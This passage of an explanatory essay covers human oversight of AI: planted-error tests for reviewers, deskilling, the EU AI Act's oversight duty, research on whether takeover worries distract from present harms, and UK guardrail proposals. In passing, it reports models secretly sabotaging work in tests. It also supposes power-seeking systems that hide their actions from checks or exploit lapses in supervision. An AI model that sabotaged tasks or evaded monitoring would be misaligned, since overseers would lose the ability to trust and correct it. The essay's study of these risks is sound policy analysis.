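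An organisation can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's work. The bank whose loan officers began to override the software less often could use this test. If the officers catch 14 of 20 planted errors before overrides fell and 13 afterwards, the software has probably improved. If they catch only four afterwards, they have probably stopped checking. The test is less informative about a power-seeking system, which might hide its actions where nobody thought to plant an error. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

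Šucha proposes a "dependency index", which compares what an institution's staff can do with AI and without it. Suppose a department scores 80 out of 100 with AI and 70 without it, and a few years later it scores 90 and 50. Its work looks better, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 40. The gap can also grow because the software has improved. Scores of 95 and 70 would give a gap of 25 even if nobody had lost skill, so the department should also track the unaided score.

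Regular practice without AI is the most direct remedy for deskilling. Šucha points out that airlines keep their pilots flying by hand. He also cites a trial in which an AI assistant saved 20,000 British civil servants about 26 minutes a day each. If they worked without it one day in ten, they would keep nine-tenths of that saving, though nobody knows whether that would be enough practice to preserve their skills. Practice also offers some protection against takeover, because a company whose engineers can run the grid by hand can disconnect an AI agent it no longer trusts and still keep the power on.

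Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. The example of the reviewer and the scans showed that this is partly right for routine work, but that example counted only ordinary errors, which don't depend on whether anyone is watching. If a system might exploit a lack of supervision, a low error rate in normal use is not enough reason to remove the supervisor.

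### The European Union's oversight duty

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for policing and border control.

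These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay gives officials time to publish the technical standards that companies will follow. But organisations must already take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI.

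A person can know about automation bias and still trust a machine too much, especially with only four minutes for each case. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Šucha objects that the Act assesses systems one at a time, while dependence builds up across dozens of ordinary ones. He compares this to testing each source of pollution separately without measuring the total. If a hospital can't treat its patients without its AI systems, a stop button is of little use.

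### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Many critics say that talk of takeover distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly argues that strategic misalignment had not appeared, while AI was already costing jobs and concentrating power. The claim about misalignment is out of date, since models have now secretly sabotaged work in tests. But talk of takeover could still distract people from present harm even if takeover is a real danger, because people have limited attention and money.

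Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. But they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely throughout.

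One result went the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. So the study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms. It is less informative about the two dangers compared here, because it covered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, not the loss of skill or judgement.

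A survey of the public can't show where governments and foundations spend their money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider question contested and cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible. Swoboda and colleagues find little sign of this in legislation. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. California is only one state, and one of Swoboda's team works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Still, Narayanan, who expects people to stay in control of AI, has said publicly that he was wrong about the distraction argument. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety have often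 benefited from each other's work, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

The opposite complaint is that attention to smaller harms distracts people from takeover. One commenter on the blog post worries that those who see bias or lost jobs as the real problem will find a clever fix for it, then go on building more dangerous systems. The commenter points out that Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion doesn't settle this, since concern about present harms might reduce concern about catastrophe even if concern about catastrophe doesn't reduce concern about present harms. Saying that "the real danger is that we grow helpless" could have this effect if listeners conclude that nobody needs to study power-seeking.

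Worry about familiar harms may also lead people to worry about powerful AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, while concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone who starts by worrying about her own skills may go on to ask who would notice if a powerful system went wrong.

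### What governments now propose

Official descriptions of the risk increasingly include both dangers. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the 2025 International AI Safety Report distinguished active loss of control from passive loss of control, which could occur if people stopped overseeing AI systems properly.

In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that he wants in an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The first addresses both dangers. It requires that AI "does what we want" and that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in", which depends on their judgement and their ability to act on it. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, checks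 by independent experts, and the use of AI for good.

He was responding partly to a letter from the AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute warned that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be enough for much more capable systems. It believes, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

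Agreement will be difficult. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The British proposals are also more specific about testing machines than about keeping people competent. Burnham offers the institute's help in evaluating companies' models, but none of the four guardrails includes training, practice without AI or tests for the people meant to step in. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which could cover the overseers as well as the machines.
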